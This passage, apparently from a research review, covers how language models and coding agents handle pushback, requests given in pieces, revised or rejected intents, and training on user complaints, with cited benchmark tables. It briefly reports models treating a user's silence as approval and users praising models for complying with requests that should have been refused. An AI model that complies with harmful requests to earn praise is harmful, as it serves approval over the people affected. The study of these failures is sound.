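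The two studies give very different impressions of how common the problem is. Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 episodes per user message in command-line sessions. Most of those sessions came from SWE-chat, whose first release had a pushback rate of 41%. Differences in definition explain at least part of the gap. Tang and colleagues could count several objections as one episode, and they dropped cases with weak evidence. SWE-chat's labelling also counted changes of direction as pushback, and it favoured pushback in doubtful cases if the message contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

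### What "resolved" measures

Tang and colleagues labelled an episode as resolved only if the conversation clearly showed that someone had fixed the problem, which was true of 1,504 episodes (9.3%). In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3.0%. The last figure was bound to be low, because the study included only episodes in which the developer had objected at some point.

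The "resolved" label doesn't require the user to be satisfied. In one episode, an agent had joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's system didn't accept. The developer pasted in the error message, and the agent replied that it would run the commands separately. That reply was enough for the episode to be labeled resolved, although the developer never confirmed that anything worked. The label also covers episodes in which developers supplied the answer themselves, perhaps because they had lost patience. It doesn't show that the result was correct either, because nobody reran the code.

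The other 90.7% are "unknown", which is different from "unresolved". Some of those developers probably got what they wanted without saying so, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Others may have fixed the code by hand, settled for it or given up, so the record may not show whether a developer was satisfied.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In field records, nobody knows for certain what the right output was. Controlled tests avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues split such tasks into small pieces of information and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. By the end, the language model had all the information in the original request, but it performed roughly 30% worse than when it got the whole request at once. The researchers attributed the drop to the models being unreliable,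 because they guess too early and then stick to their guesses.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on writing code, querying databases, choosing actions for a program to take, and solving maths problems. They also tried a remedy, in which a second model rewrites the conversation as a single complete request before the first answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four tasks.

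| Model | Whole request at once | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper argues that the models can do the tasks but misread the user. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next piece of information. The model takes this as agreement and builds on its mistake. To prevent this, the rewriting model uses a few rules learned from earlier failures, including that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it.

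Rewriting the request recovered about three-fifths of the loss for each model, while a tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation helped GPT-4o-mini by only three points. This supports the view that forgetting isn't the main problem, but it doesn't settle the argument with Laban. Rewriting also removes the model's bad guesses from the conversation, which should help whether the model had misread the user or was just unreliable. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the information needed to resolve the ambiguity. But in this test, the conversation contains all the information by the last message, so a better model could in principle use it.

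Under both explanations, a user who has learned what she wants from several rejected drafts will often do better to write it all down in a new conversation than to add one more correction to the old one.

### Requests that change

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested simulated conversations in which users revise or replace earlier requests as well as add to them. For example, a person looking for a restaurant in New York might add that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or ask to book a table instead. The researchers took problems from four existing benchmarks and wrote earlier messages leading up to each one, so that every conversation ended with the benchmark's original request, which had a known answer.

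They tested nine models. GPT 5.5's scores, in percent, show how much the kind of change matters.

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details revealed later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
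| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The software test had only 50 problems, so the apparent improvement after revisions is a difference of two problems. A few models did far worse on this test. GPT 5.1's score fell from 72% to zero after all six changes, often because it ran out of allowed searches and commands.

A revision rejects a value and supplies the right one, and GPT 5.5 lost at most four points after two revisions. Switching to a related task was usually harder because the model had to identify which earlier details still applied. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's database score after two switches from 65% to 75%. This was still below the 80% it reached with a single message, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered its score even when the request was clear.

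### Rejected ideas that linger

Sometimes a user considers a change and then decides against it, which should leave the task as it was. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that merely mentioning the change can lead to wrong answers. In their example, a user is working out the cost of four bags, asks about buying two instead, and then decides to stay with four. The right answer is still $300, but a model may give the price of two bags.

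They built 414 tasks in coding, databases, maths and program actions, then gave eight models several versions of each. The averages were as follows.

| How the user presented the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| In one message, with a change proposed and rejected | 84.2% |
| Over several messages | 55.4% |
| Over several messages, with two clarifications added | 51.0% |
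| Over several messages, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several messages, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Splitting the task lowered scores by 36 points, by far the largest drop. The rejected change lowered them by another 8 points, but more than half of that drop also occurred when the user only added harmless clarifications, so the extra conversation was part of the problem. The wrong answers are more direct evidence of the rejected change's effect, since the rejected idea appeared in about 60% of the new errors across ten models.

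Accuracy fell further with repetition. In tests with four models, it dropped by 20.8 points after the user had proposed and rejected four different changes, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification. Accuracy stayed high for some combinations of model and task. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna solved at least 85% of the coding tasks in every multi-message version.

In the learning models, a rejected rule never returns to the candidate set. But a language model generates each reply from the whole conversation, which still includes everything the user has rejected. The users in this experiment rejected their own suggestions, not the model's drafts, but a conversation full of rejected drafts could plausibly have the same effect. If so, each rejection would rule out one option but make the next reply slightly less reliable.

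Chen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training small models to answer a long conversation as an identical model would if given only the final request. Across four models, average accuracy after a rejected change rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The method worked better for accepted changes, where accuracy rose from 41.0% to 50.9%.

### Complaints as training data

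Developers could also learn from the complaints in their chat logs instead of asking users to fill in surveys. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and nearly all of that feedback was negative.

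To get enough training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini find the complaints. It did this poorly on complete conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of the messages that did. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or with access to the complaint. The researchers trained two small, older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these conversations at a time. The table shows the results for WildChat on two tests, one with short questions (MT-Bench) and one with longer and harder requests from real users (WildBench).

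| Training data | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a better model, since random requests worked nearly as well or better. Using the complaints helped both models with short questions and hurt both with long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is unhelpful when the request is already precise.

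A complaint is also good evidence of what the person complaining wants, but much weaker evidence of what other users want. If one user asks for a summary and then complains that it lacks detail, this method trains the model to give a detailed summary to everyone who sends the same first message. The study couldn't measure how well the new answers served the users who had complained, because those users never saw them and GPT-4 did the grading.

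The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce those answers too.

### What this evidence can show about convergence

To find out whether rejecting outputs leads to what a person wants, researchers need evidence of what she wants that is independent of her final acceptance. Field records don't provide it. A commit shows that the developer accepted the code, but the code may not be what she intended.

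The controlled tests have an independent standard only because the researchers wrote the request first. Their simulated users have a fixed target and state all of it before the end, so the tests measure how well a model follows a request given in pieces. They can't show whether a person could have reached the same target by rejecting outputs. They also can't show how criteria drift would affect the result, because a simulated user's target never changes in response to an output.

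In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried to make simulated users more like real ones. Their system takes a recorded session and lists each outcome the user wanted, what would satisfy it, and what led her to raise or drop it. A simulated user then uses this list to respond to a new agent's actions. Over 89 sessions, the simulated replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and 45 when the simulator had to write three in a row. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

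The simulated user reflected some of what the real user cared about. Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The second agent did better in 66% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. But the list of wants comes partly from outcomes that the real user accepted without comment. If a manager didn't notice that a report used last year's figures, a simulation of her could treat those figures as what she wanted. Better simulation wouldn't remove this error, because it is already in the record.

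The same researchers showed 16 people simulated replays of their own sessions with three different agents. Fourteen of them changed how they ranked the agents, and ten changed their first choice. The replays were imperfect, but the results suggest that people's opinions of a system depend on which alternatives they have seen.

### A study of acceptance and later satisfaction

A better study would recruit people with a real task whose result they will use, such as managers preparing a report for a hiring decision. Before seeing any drafts, each manager would write down what she wants and how she would recognize it. The system wouldn't see these notes. The notes would be incomplete, but they would record her intent before any draft could influence it.

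The researchers would then randomly assign the managers to three groups. One group could only accept or reject each draft, and another could also give reasons. The third would see the same number of drafts, but the system would not learn from their verdicts. This third group matters because people who see six drafts may find a good one by luck, or may learn what they want just by reading.

When a manager stops, the researchers would ask whether the draft is what she wanted, good enough, or just the last one she has time for. They would also show half the managers one more draft that differs from the accepted one in one important way. If many of them switch, they had accepted drafts that were only good enough. Managers who give up would stay in the study, unlike the programmers who drop out of SWE-chat.

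Auditors with access to the staff records would check every final draft without knowing which group it came from. A month after the hiring decision, each manager would again rate the report she had accepted, first from her own experience and then after reading the audit. The difference between these two ratings would show how much a hidden fault matters to her once she knows about it. She would also rate two of the drafts she had rejected. If she now preferred one of them, her standards may have changed or she may have been wrong the first time, and the researchers could ask her which.

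Finally, the system would predict how she would judge several new reports, including some for situations that never came up, such as a quarter when costs go over budget. A system that had only found an acceptable draft would do no better on these than one that relied only on what managers generally like.

The study wouldn't need a huge sample. If 70% of one group and 85% of the other were still satisfied after a month, about 120 people in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting people to reply a month later would be harder, and missing replies could bias the results because those who don't reply may be the ones who gave up on the system.
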